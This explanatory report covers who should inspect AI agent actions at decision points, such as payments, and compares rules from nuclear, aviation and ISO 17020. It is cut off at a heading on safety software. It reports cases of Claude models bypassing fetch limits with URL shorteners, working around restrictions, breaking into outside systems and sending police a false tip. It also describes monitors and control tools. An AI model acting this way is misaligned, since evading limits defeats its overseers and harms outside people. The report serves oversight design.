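# Who inspects AI agents at their decision points, and what qualifies the inspector

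## AI agent pipelines and their decision points

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and acting on other systems. For example, an agent can open an unpaid invoice, look up the order behind it and pay it, rather than just explain it as a chatbot would. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and some have begun to link several in a chain, with each passing its work to the next. Nobody watches every step of such a chain, since that would defeat its purpose. But a person or another system should check the few steps that move money or commit the company to something it can't easily reverse, before those steps take effect. It is difficult to decide who or what is qualified to do this.

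### Agents, harnesses and handoffs

There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Most accounts, though, describe a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report to the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available, observes the result, and repeats. A large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, does the planning. The model cannot pay an invoice by itself; it can only write a request, such as the name of a payment tool with an amount and an account number, and other software has to carry it out.

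That other software is the harness. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses the word for everything that connects a model's output to action in the outside world. Reid and colleagues call part of it, chiefly tools and memory, the "scaffold", but the wider sense is more useful for discussing inspection. The harness holds the tools, which are functions such as "find order" or "post entry", and the permissions, which set which tools an agent may call, on which accounts and up to what amount. When the model writes a request, the harness checks it against those permissions, runs the tool or refuses, adds a line to a log, and returns the result to the model as text. A checkpoint is a place where the harness waits for approval before it runs the tool.

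The stop sits in the harness. A company can also instruct the model to ask before paying, but IMDA warns that a model may bypass or "forget" such an instruction. For riskier actions, IMDA prefers restrictions that the surrounding system enforces.

An agent pipeline is one or more agents, with their tools and permissions, that pass work from step to step. IMDA describes three common arrangements: agents in a line, each working from the previous one's output; a supervising agent that calls specialist agents as if they were tools; and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand off to one another as needed. Dividing the work lets a company give each agent only the permissions it needs for its part, but it also adds handoffs, where things can go wrong.

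Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the booking agent an accurate but incomplete note in plain English. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form instead, the blank field for the departure airport would have prompted a question. The error happens one step before the harmful purchase, so an inspector who looked only at the purchase would see a valid booking.

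Elaborate networks of agents are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, had not yet seen one deliberately connect agents across several business functions. When a company does arrange agents in stages, the handoffs are usually discrete, and often only one agent is active at a time.

### Which steps need a check

A decision point is a step at which a pipeline commits to an action that matters or is hard to undo. Reading an invoice, adding up its lines and searching for the order are not decision points. A sensible first step is to exclude everything that changes nothing outside the agent. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats agents' actions as risks to price, excludes internal reasoning and counts an action only if it changes some outside state, such as a ledger, a payment or a message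 to a third party, and the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change on its own. It pairs "pay invoice" with "draft payment for approval", which takes much the same work but moves no money until someone accepts the draft.

This cut already removes a lot. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They put 62.1% in the class with no outside effect and 21.5% in the irreversible class. These percentages are rough. AI helped draft the labels, and when Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Of the 73 that differed, 67 moved to a more serious class. The sample drew heavily on the classes in between, so agreement over the whole list may be better.

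Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs, which contained 8,761 tool calls. A simple rule that distinguished reads from writes would have stopped the agents 1,895 times, at more than one call in five. That is about 1.6 stops per run, which becomes unmanageable for a company with thousands of runs a day. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the usual term, approval fatigue, for what happens when people see too many prompts and click "approve" by reflex. It proposes a gate with rules that block some actions outright and pass low-risk ones automatically, so that only the rest reach a person. A decision point therefore has to be narrower than "any write".

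The most obvious test of an action is how much harm follows if it is wrong. A subtler test is whether it can be reversed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility above the four other properties on its list because it "converts an error into a cost". However, an undo command does not guarantee full reversal. Waghmare and Sufi consider an action fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever must restore it already has the authority to do so, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Delay makes restoration harder. When they restored a file from a saved copy after a later edit to a different paragraph, the restoration erased that edit in all four trials.

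An agent's actions can also affect people who never asked for it. Shi and DiFranzo want attention concentrated before consequential and hard-to-reverse changes, where uncertainty is high, and where the action affects people other than the person who delegated it. For example, a supplier whose payment is misdirected can't log in to the buyer's system and may not learn of the error until weeks later.

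Applying these tests takes judgment, and careful people reach different answers. Dayos, a Singapore software company that supplied a case study to IMDA, scored its internal IT tickets on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent now closes 60% of tickets with no engineer involved, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and does not touch the last 10%. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible and leaves them to the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft scheme for stating what a financial firm's agents may do, grades changes to permissions as irreversible. That grade is more accurate, because withdrawing an intruder's access does not undo any copying the intruder has already done.

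"Decision-point monitoring" describes checking at such steps but is not a settled term. IMDA refers to "significant checkpoints or action boundaries", and Shi and DiFranzo refer to checkpoint placement.

### A purchasing pipeline

Paying suppliers is a good example because the work is routine and the losses can be large. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them, detecting duplicates, proposing payments and executing them. In a simplified version, one agent reads incoming invoices. A second matches each invoice to the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy) and the delivery note (what arrived), a comparison that accountants call a three-way match. A third handles exceptions, which are invoices that fail to match. A fourth releases payment and enters it in the ledger, the company's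 record of what it owes and has paid. Nearly all of the steps are lookups and comparisons, but four are decision points.

The earliest decision point is whether to accept changed bank details. A supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, sends a new account number, and an agent updates the supplier's record. Every later payment then uses the new number. If the message was a fraud, the payment that sends the money away will still show the right supplier, the right amount and a matching order. The edit itself looks like an ordinary internal write, which Hsu and colleagues grade as reversible, and a clerk could restore the old number in seconds. They also point out that several agents can together carry out an action that none of them could carry out alone, with one retrieving data, another building a transaction and a third submitting it. In this case, the commitment happens when the agent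 edits the record, well before any money moves.

Clearing an exception means deciding that a mismatch does not matter, or that there is none. *TRACE* (2026) includes a worked example of a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent followed a written procedure that required no procurement review below $50,000, although company policy had since lowered the threshold to $25,000. The agent's own queries showed that the supplier's record was flagged for procurement review and that procurement approval was still pending on the purchase order. The agent noted that the amounts agreed and treated the three-way match as satisfied. Because no exception reached a person, an inspector at this point needs to see some of the invoices that passed as well as those that failed.

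Releasing payment is the clearest of the four, and Hsu and colleagues class moving funds as irreversible. The main problem is timing. In one task in *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, the agent must accept certain evidence before deciding to pay a check. The interface accepts the decision even if the agent has not done so, and evidence that turns up later does not authorise the earlier payment. A payment going through therefore does not prove that it was in order. Approval can also come too early. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) traces how a request becomes a goal, a plan, a tool call and then a concrete operation, and notes that an approval may cover an earlier version than the one that runs. Whoever approves a payment should see the actual payee, account and amount, at a stop like the hold points used in nuclear construction.

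The last step is writing to the ledger. A bookkeeper can cancel a wrong entry with a second one, but by then other people may have used the figure for a report, a tax return or the next round of payments. The agent may also be wrong about whether it wrote anything. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on tasks that included matching invoices before posting them. In the twelve kinds of task that change a system's state, it made the first state-changing operation return an ambiguous reply. When the operation had gone through, the agents completed 67 of 180 attempts, close to the 70 of 180 they completed with normal replies. When it had not, they completed 14. In 235 of the 310 attempts in which the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully looked up the true state nor successfully retried the operation. Stronger models may do better,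 but a check at this point has to read the ledger itself, because an agent may report that it has "submitted" an entry that does not exist.

### Who does the checking

An accounts clerk, a fixed rule, a second AI model or some mixture could do the check at each of the four points, and current practice includes several of these. IMDA asks for human approval at significant checkpoints and suggests supplementing this with agents that monitor other agents. Reid and colleagues propose using fixed rules or a separate model to screen what passes at each handoff. At Dayos, sometimes the employee who raised the ticket confirms an action and sometimes a qualified engineer does.

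Public descriptions of agent systems often leave unclear where work is checked and whether the checker is independent. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public artifacts, of which 46 were research papers and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each, they recorded whether a reader could clearly identify particular functions of the harness. Tool use was clearly visible in 40 artifacts, checkpoint placement in 6, and validator independence (whether whatever checks the work is separate from the agent that did it) in 4.

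Another 40 artifacts were rated "partial" for checkpoints. A general mention of a human in the loop was rated "partial" at most, unless it was clear when the person steps in and for which actions. To count as independent, a checker had to be separate from the acting component or use meaningfully different evidence. A second call to the same model did not automatically qualify, since both calls can miss the same errors.

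Shi and DiFranzo used a purposive sample. They started from known sources, searched outwards through scholarly databases and official documentation, and kept items with enough detail to code at least two functions. They call the resulting set "visibility rich rather than representative". One person did most of the coding, and the paper gives no estimate from an independent second coder. Shi and DiFranzo also state that the audit measures public visibility, not the controls that exist. It could therefore miss excellent checkpoints at a company that publishes nothing about them.

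Some of the low counts reflect the type of source, since a paper on how well an agent books flights has little reason to describe how its actions are approved. Yet among the 17 sources that were not research papers, which should be the most likely to describe such arrangements, only one made checkpoint placement clear and only one made validator independence clear. A supplier or auditor who relied on documents like these could seldom tell where the check falls or whether the checker is independent of the agent, though this does not mean that deployed pipelines go unchecked.

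## What an inspector is, compared with a monitor, an auditor and an overseer

Checking an agent can mean several different jobs. One person watches a screen for alerts, another reviews last quarter's payments, and a third must sign before money leaves the account. Only the person who signs can be an inspector at a decision point.

An inspector is a person, a program or both that checks a specific item against a stated requirement and gives a verdict that determines the next step. Suppose the purchasing pipeline is about to pay a supplier $9,000. The item is this payment, including its payee, account number and amount. The requirement might be that the supplier has confirmed the account number by phone. The verdict is pass or fail, and the harness sends the money only after a pass.

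### Removing the conditions one at a time

Without a specific item, the judgment is about the payments agent in general, for example that it handled invoices well this quarter. That may be true, but it doesn't establish whether a particular invoice is fraudulent.

Without a stated requirement, a reviewer can still look at the payment and say that it seems fine, but nobody can work out how many faults the reviewer missed, because nobody has said what counts as a fault. The requirement can be broad, such as "the account belongs to the supplier we ordered from", as long as somebody sets it down before the check. A broad requirement leaves room for experienced people to catch frauds that no written rule describes.

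An examination without a verdict produces only observations. A program that reports "bank details changed on Tuesday" provides useful information, but someone else still has to decide whether to pay.

The remaining condition, that the inspection affects whether the work proceeds, is the one least supported by ordinary usage. If a surveyor inspects a house and the buyer ignores the report, people still call it an inspection. The narrower meaning is more useful at a decision point, because if a failed check changes nothing, the money still goes to the fraudster.

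### The neighbouring roles

A monitor watches a stream of events and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Whether anything stops depends on who receives the alert and how fast they respond. Public descriptions of agent systems cover monitoring much better than inspection. Of the 63 artifacts that Shi and DiFranzo audited, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed. They argue that being able to observe an agent can replace accountability, leaving users to verify the work after it is too late to intervene.

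The same kind of software can do either job, depending on where it is placed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two sets of its tools in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. One is a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so it meets all four conditions. The other tools read transcripts, the records of finished test runs, for signs of similar escapes. They found mistakes in how Anthropic had set up its test environments, but only after models had used them.

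An auditor judges a system or an organisation, usually afterwards and often from samples. eCFR's *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, the online text of the US rules for airline maintenance, shows how this differs from inspection. An airline must list the items that need inspection and set standards for accepting or rejecting them. It must also keep analysing how well its inspection programme performs. An inspector rejects a bad repair, while analysts check whether inspectors are catching bad repairs in general.

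An overseer holds general responsibility. Under the same rules, an airline that hires an outside firm for maintenance remains primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft. The airline's representative in charge of the contracted work does not have to watch constantly but must be available when a decision is needed. An overseer can often halt a whole operation, but usually has not looked at the particular repair or payment.

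An evaluator tests a model, usually before release, to learn what it can do and tends to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Such a result can help a company decide where to use the model, but it can't establish whether a particular payment is sound. It also shows that a test can contain decision points of its own.

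An incident investigator starts from something that has gone wrong and works back to its causes. Anthropic's assessment of the UK test is an example, and it appeared eleven weeks after the institute first reported the problem.

One person or program can hold two of these roles, so the table sorts jobs rather than people.

| Role | Timing | Object | Output | Power to stop an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
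| Inspector | Before the action takes effect | One action or piece of work | Pass or fail against a stated requirement | Yes, for that action |
| Monitor | Continuous | A stream of events | Alerts and records | None unless someone responds in time |
| Auditor | Usually afterwards, at intervals | A system or organisation | Findings and an opinion | No, though findings may change later practice |
| Evaluator | Usually before release | A model's behaviour in tests | Scores and observed behaviours | No, though results may delay a release |
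| Overseer | Throughout | The whole operation | Policies, appointments and decisions | Yes, but seldom after examining the single action |
| Incident investigator | After harm or a near miss | One event and its causes | An account of causes, often with recommendations | No, since the action has already happened |

### Hard cases

A dashboard that turns red when a payment looks odd compares a specific item with a stated threshold, and the colour is a verdict of sorts. If nobody has to act on it, the payment goes ahead and the dashboard is only a monitor. A rule that no payment leaves while the dashboard is red would make it part of an inspection.

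A critic agent inside the same loop is a less clear case. Suppose one model drafts a payment and a second criticises the draft before the first sends it. The critic is an adviser if the first model can disregard the criticism, but it meets the definition of an inspector if the harness blocks the payment tool until the critic approves the draft. It may still be a bad inspector, and whether anyone should rely on it depends on how separate it is from the agent. Shi and DiFranzo warn of "substitution", in which the system that acted also generates the explanation and validation used to justify the action.

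The agent waits for the user to click "approve", so the click has an effect, but the user may not have examined the action. If the prompt reads "Proceed with payment?" and shows neither payee nor account, the user has nothing to compare with a requirement and is only giving permission. A company needs someone to authorise its spending, but permission doesn't show whether the payment is correct. The click completes an inspection if the user sees the payment details, knows what they should match and compares them.

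A fixed rule that blocks payments above $10,000 meets all four conditions, so it counts as an inspector, but it inspects only the amount. It would pass a $9,000 payment to a thief, or an $18,000 payment that an agent had split into two smaller ones, each under the limit. Agents do sometimes get around limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to bypass limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

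A reviewer who can object but not stop anything is an adviser. Shi and DiFranzo mention a validator that can inspect the final state of a piece of work but lacks the authority to stop its deployment. A reviewer has an intermediate role if an objection holds the action until a named manager answers it. The reviewer and the manager are then the inspector together. The manager needs to understand the item about as well as the reviewer does, because the manager decides whether the action goes ahead.

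### Why an inspector needs authority to stop the action

The argument for stopping authority has four premises.

Premise 1: Some actions at decision points cause harm that nobody can fully undo afterwards.

Premise 2: The purpose of an inspection at such a point is to prevent that harm, and not only to record it.

Premise 3: An inspection prevents the harm only if the action waits for the verdict and does not run after a fail.

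If the inspector has no authority to stop an action, whether the action waits and whether a failing result stands depend on someone or something that may not have examined the action.

Conclusion: An inspector at such a point needs authority to stop the action.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since agents already move money and send messages. A company could reject Premise 2 by saying it only wants to learn from its mistakes. A monitor or an auditor is enough for that, but the company should not count on either to prevent a loss. Premise 3 is mostly about timing. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after the payment or the message "records consent too late".

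Premise 4 is the most open to doubt, because an adviser everyone listens to prevents as much harm as an inspector with a veto. But that is true only while the person with the power keeps listening, and that person is most likely to stop when a deadline or a large contract is at stake.

The inspector's authority can be narrow: it covers holding back a single action, and need not extend to deciding what happens instead. The inspector's decision need not be final either. For example, US airline rules let only certain supervisors overrule an inspector. But the action has to stay on hold until the inspector answers. If a payment goes out automatically after ten minutes without an answer, it will go out uninspected whenever the inspector is away.

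A fail must also bind the agent. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). An agent like that may respond to a rejected payment by looking for another way to pay, so the stop must also cover other ways of reaching the same result.

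One objection is that stopping an agent for inspection causes delay, and most of the delayed actions will be sound. A discount for early payment may lapse while an invoice waits for a signature. In some work the delay is dangerous, as when a security agent needs to disconnect a hacked computer. Where waiting would do more harm than an occasional error, the agent should act and someone should check afterwards. The risk of delay is a good reason to keep hold points few and to use fast automated checks at some of them. But it doesn't justify having an inspector without the authority to stop an action, because such an inspector avoids delay only by letting the action run before the verdict.

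Inspectors who can block an action also come under pressure to approve it. Colleagues will press whoever signs off on a payment to release it, and a long queue causes approval fatigue as well. An adviser with no veto would probably speak more frankly in some offices. But taking the veto away from inspectors moves the pressure to whoever holds it next, who may well be a manager with a deadline and less knowledge of the item. It is better to keep others from overruling or punishing inspectors who say no.

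The objection that actions are easy to reverse is stronger, because it contradicts Premise 1 for a great many actions. If a clerk can restore a deleted draft in seconds, an inspector who holds up every deletion wastes time. The objection is right about those cases. But an error is easy to reverse only when someone notices it soon, so a company that relies on reversal is relying on its monitoring.

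### A false police tip, found ten weeks later

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented witness statement to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). One page was about a real homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and invited the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, and the model left the name and contact fields empty, according to Anthropic's report as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

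Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on September 28. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), it had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving the scenarios it considered lower-risk until last. The police say they learned of the submission on October 7, while Anthropic says October 8. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The harm was small because the tip ended up in spam and never reached homicide investigators, but Novaknown points out that nothing on Anthropic's side had caught it.

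A reviewer who checks after the act knows how things turned out, can look for patterns across many runs and doesn't delay anyone. Such checking can also cover far more runs than any approval queue could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, prompted by four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

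However, a search like this finds only what someone thought to look for, in the places they thought to look. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which the models had internet access. That set included a break-in from January, which staff came across only in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside investigator. The report on the larger search came out on September 9, and the false tip surfaced nineteen days later. Anthropic considers the tip and similar cases much less severe than the break-ins, so a search for break-ins could easily have missed them.

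A fault that is discovered late also has time to recur. Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August, according to press accounts that Novaknown collected. Officials processed none of the applications. If someone had caught the tip in July, Anthropic might have restricted form submissions before the agents submitted most of the applications.

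### What a check before submission would have needed to know

An inspector would first have had to recognise the step as a decision point. Filling in a form commits nobody to anything until the agent sends it, and it isn't always obvious which click sends it. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page", in Anthropic's words as quoted by Novaknown. An inspector who relied on the agent's description of its next step could have made the same mistake. It is safer to check whether the request about to leave the browser carries data to an outside site.

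The inspector would also have needed to know who would receive the text. Although Anthropic's view is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content", the police would have received a first-person statement from a possible witness, with nothing to mark it as an example. The web page was enough to establish this, if the inspector could see it.

An inspector could have judged whether the statement was true without knowing anything about the murder. The agent is software running a test and had seen nobody on that street, and the page gave no description for anyone to match. An inspector who saw the page and the draft side by side could have rejected the tip in a minute, but one who saw only a summary, such as "completed example task on a public website", would probably have approved it.

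An inspector would have had no clear requirement to apply. Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to a company statement quoted by ABC News. An inspector might have argued that false evidence in a murder case is destructive, but one who followed the list literally would have let it through. In the test where Claude was supposed to stop before the final step, the requirement was clear, but evidently nothing outside the model enforced it.

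For a test like the one in July, the simplest requirement would have been that no agent sends a form to a site Anthropic doesn't control. A fixed rule could enforce that without an inspector who understands police tips, and probably without hampering the test much. A company whose agents file forms for customers can't use such a rule. Its inspector would need to know who receives each form, what evidence supports each statement in it, and whether the customer has authorised the filing.

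Anthropic stopped the test process on the day it found the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to the police statement that Novaknown quotes. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that blocked every reported case when it tried them. That result is encouraging but limited, since Anthropic presumably had those cases when it built the tools. It also doesn't measure how many sound actions the tools would block, or how well they would handle a mistake that nobody has seen yet.

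## How nuclear, aviation and software assurance define the inspector

Nuclear power, aviation and safety software had rules about who may approve work whose faults could kill people long before AI agents existed. These rules can be compared on five questions: what needs inspection, who may inspect it, what the inspector has to know, how separate the inspector has to be from the work, and who can overrule the verdict. The three fields use the same terms, but their rules differ, so an inspector who counts as independent in one may not in another.

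### Nuclear work

The inspection requirement appears in two US regulations on nuclear quality. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations covers the parts of a plant that prevent accidents or limit their effects. Section 72.160 covers the storage of spent fuel in nearly the same words. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US regulations, has Appendix B as it stood in August 2026, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee inspection* page has the text of Section 72.160.

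Section 72.160 applies to "activities affecting quality", and the inspector verifies that the work matches the documented instructions, procedures and drawings. The company must examine, measure or test the work at each operation where quality depends on such a check. A single check at the end would often miss faults hidden by later work. For example, nobody can easily look at the weld on a canister once a crew has lowered it into a concrete cask. Similarly, in the purchasing pipeline, a payment to the right supplier for the right amount can hide a fraudulent change of bank details made the week before.

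If nobody can inspect the product, the company has to monitor the methods, equipment and people instead. When neither inspection nor monitoring is enough alone, the company has to do both.

Section 72.160 requires inspectors to be "individuals other than those who performed the activity". They can work for the same company, since the inspection may be "by or for the organization performing the activity". The section does not list what an inspector has to know. Appendix B has only a general criterion, which requires the company to train people whose work affects quality until they are proficient at it.

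Having someone other than the welder inspect a weld guarantees little independence, because the inspector could be the welder's friend, working the same shift under the same foreman and deadline. Appendix B's first criterion also requires that people who check quality have enough authority and organisational freedom to report problems, and enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

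The rule's best-known device is the hold point, a step that work may not pass without the inspector's consent. Section 72.160 gives this role to the company's designated representative, who must do the "witnessing or inspecting" at each hold point. The section doesn't create any hold points itself, but if a project needs them, the company must list each one in the appropriate documents before the work reaches it. The section contains no procedure for overruling a representative who withholds consent.

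Inspection plans in construction and manufacturing often include witness points as well. The crew tells the inspector when a step will happen, and the inspector may come and watch, but the work goes ahead if nobody turns up. The names are a little confusing, because an inspector at a hold point may also do nothing more than witness the work, but there the work stops if the inspector is absent.

A company that messages a manager half an hour before each large payment, and pays unless the manager objects, has set up a witness point. That may be enough for payments the bank can recall, but payments it can't recall need a hold point.

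### Airline maintenance

US airline rules are much more specific about the inspector. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each airline to keep a list of "required inspections" that covers at least the work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts.

This test is based on the consequences of a job, regardless of its difficulty. Tightening a bolt is easy, but it belongs on the list if a loose bolt could bring down the aircraft. By the same test, a change to a supplier's bank details belongs on a company's list even though a clerk can make it in seconds.

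The airline's manual must also contain procedures to ensure that every required inspection happens, that someone reinspects work that failed the first time, and that work interrupted by a shift change is complete before the aircraft returns to service. Steps get lost when work is interrupted. An agent that receives an ambiguous reply from the ledger and never finds out whether its entry went through is in much the same position as a mechanic who goes home with a panel half closed.

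*Required inspection personnel*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an inspector to be "appropriately certificated, properly trained, qualified, and authorized". The airline, or the contractor that inspects for it, keeps a current list of inspectors by name and job title, with the inspections each one may perform. Each inspector also receives written information on the extent and limits of their authority. An inspector authorised to inspect engines may therefore have no authority to inspect flight controls, however experienced they are.

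Few companies that put "a human in the loop" of an agent pipeline could produce a list showing who may release payments, up to what amount, to which kinds of supplier, and what training each person has received.

Airline rules, like the nuclear ones, bar anyone from performing a required inspection of their own work. They also require a company that does both maintenance and required inspections to separate the two functions below the level at which one person is responsible for both. One executive can run both departments, but the inspectors and mechanics beneath that executive must have different bosses. While performing a required inspection, the inspector must also be under the supervision and control of an inspection unit. So an airline can't have a mechanic briefly act as inspector on a colleague's work while the hangar manager supervises them both.

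By the same logic, only supervisors within the inspection unit, or someone at the level with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance, may overrule an inspector. The head of maintenance, who is responsible for the aircraft and has a deadline to meet, may not. This is a good rule but an imperfect one, because the executive in charge of both functions also answers for late departures. Still, overruling an inspector takes a deliberate decision by a senior person whom everyone can identify, and that alone probably discourages people from doing it casually.

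Another rule deals with a fault that a ban on self-inspection would miss. Two-engine aircraft on long routes far from an airport need one engine to keep working if the other fails, but both could fail if one technician makes the same mistake on each. The rules therefore bar an airline from servicing the same or substantially similar critical systems during one visit if bad work could make such a system fail. If this is unavoidable, either different technicians must do the work, or a second qualified person must directly supervise the one who does both. In either case, a qualified person must then carry out a verification test.

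The airline must also review its operations for common-cause effects and systemic errors if its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over twelve months exceeds a set limit. For the longest of these routes, the limit is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours.

The idea applies to agents more directly than most of aviation's rules do. A company that uses one model both to pay invoices and to check the payments takes the same risk as an airline that lets one technician service both engines, even if a separate copy of the model does the checking.

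### Accredited inspection bodies

Specialist firms carry out many inspections of lifts, cranes and pressure vessels, and ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for these "inspection bodies". A new edition appeared in March 2026. The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, the Australian association that accredits inspection bodies, compares it clause by clause with the 2012 edition.

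The standard leaves it to the client, a regulator or the inspection scheme to determine what needs inspection. It requires the inspection body, before starting, to clearly identify the item and ensure that the requirements are "adequately defined, documented, and understood". If the item doesn't match its description, the body must record this and contact the client before proceeding.

An inspection body can be a whole company or a defined part of one, so a manufacturer's own inspection department can qualify. Annex A sorts bodies by their independence. In the 2012 edition, Type A bodies were independent third parties, Type B bodies were separate in-house units that served only their parent organisation, and Type C bodies could combine inspection with other work in one organisation as long as they kept the two separate. The 2026 edition keeps Type A and groups all other bodies as "Type non-A".

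A Type A inspection body and its staff can't design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or similar competing items. The body can't belong to a company that does any of these things. It also can't be linked to such a company through shared owners, board members or senior management, or through contracts, if the link could influence the outcome of an inspection.

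Because "use" is included, a company's own team could not be Type A if it checked payments made by an agent the company bought from a supplier, even though the company didn't build the agent. A team at the supplier could not be Type A either.

A non-A body must have safeguards that separate responsibility for inspection from responsibility for other work. The same person may not both inspect an item and design, make, supply, install or maintain it, unless an inspection scheme explicitly allows this and it doesn't compromise the results. It seems hard to verify from the results alone that they weren't compromised, because they wouldn't show a fault that a self-inspector overlooked.

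Merging Types B and C simplifies the standard, but a customer who reads "Type non-A" on a certificate can't tell whether the inspector works in a separate department or alongside the person who did the work. A company that borrows these labels for its agents should state which arrangement it means. One inspection body can also hold different types for different activities, so the label applies to the activity rather than the whole body.

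The standard's competence requirements are its most useful part here because they describe a process and not just a credential. An inspection body must determine what competence each activity needs, including where an inspector has to use professional judgement. It then selects, trains, authorises and monitors people, and keeps training them. New inspectors have an induction period and a mentored period working with an authorised colleague. Later, competent colleagues monitor them at a set frequency, and the results count towards whether they keep their authorisation. Each inspector must also be observed while inspecting, unless there is enough other evidence that they are still competent.

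Besides the rules, inspectors need to know the technology behind the item they inspect, how people use it, which defects can occur, and how significant a deviation is. An inspector of the purchasing pipeline would need to know what the payment policy allows, how invoice fraud works, and which mismatches are harmless.

A client who disagrees with a verdict can appeal to the inspection body, which must publish how it handles appeals. People who took no part in the original decision must make the new one, or review and approve it. This is less independent than a court because the body decides the appeal itself, but the client can't simply overrule the inspector. The client may still be able to ignore the inspector, because nothing in these clauses stops a factory from running a crane after a bad report. The power to enforce a verdict has to come from a law, a contract or the client's own rules,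 and in an agent pipeline it has to come from the harness.

### When an AI gives the verdict

Clause 6.2.9 of the 2026 edition lists artificial intelligence among the technologies a body may use "in connection with inspections", along with computers, automated equipment, augmented reality and remote inspection. The body must ensure that the technology is suitable and adequate, that procedures protect the integrity and security of the data, and that hardware and software get the maintenance they need.

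The clause comes under "Facilities and equipment", while mentoring, authorisation and observation come under "Personnel". This division works well when an AI assists an inspector. If a program measures a crack in a photograph and an inspector decides whether the crack is acceptable, the equipment rules cover the program and the personnel rules cover the inspector. If the program makes that decision, the personnel rules no longer cover the decision-maker. On their own, the equipment rules would let an inspection body use the program as soon as it was "suitable and adequate".

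Other clauses count against that reading. The body must have enough competent persons for its inspections. Its methods must address results from AI and activities where the inspector's judgement may rely on technology. This wording presupposes an inspector with their own judgement. Authorised personnel must sign or otherwise approve each report, which must be traceable to whoever performed the inspection. These clauses most naturally mean that a person remains the inspector and the AI is an instrument.

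A body could probably still satisfy the wording by having an authorised employee approve the AI's verdicts in batches. The employee would formally be the inspector without having examined anything, like a user who clicks "approve" on a prompt that shows neither the payee nor the account.

It would be better if an AI that gives verdicts had to meet both sets of requirements. For its mentored period, the AI would give verdicts on real payments for some weeks while an experienced clerk made the actual decisions, and someone would compare the two. In place of observation at work, someone would regularly recheck a sample of its verdicts, including payments it passed, and the AI would lose its authorisation if the results were bad.

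Unlike the personnel rules, the equipment rules require a body that finds defective equipment to take it out of service and examine how the defect affected earlier inspections. This matters for AI because a model that misreads one supplier's invoice format has probably misread every invoice in that format since the company installed it, while a tired clerk's mistake may be a single slip. The body must also validate changes to the software that processes its inspection data before using them. For an AI inspector, that would include each new version of the model.

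### Safety software and IEC 61508

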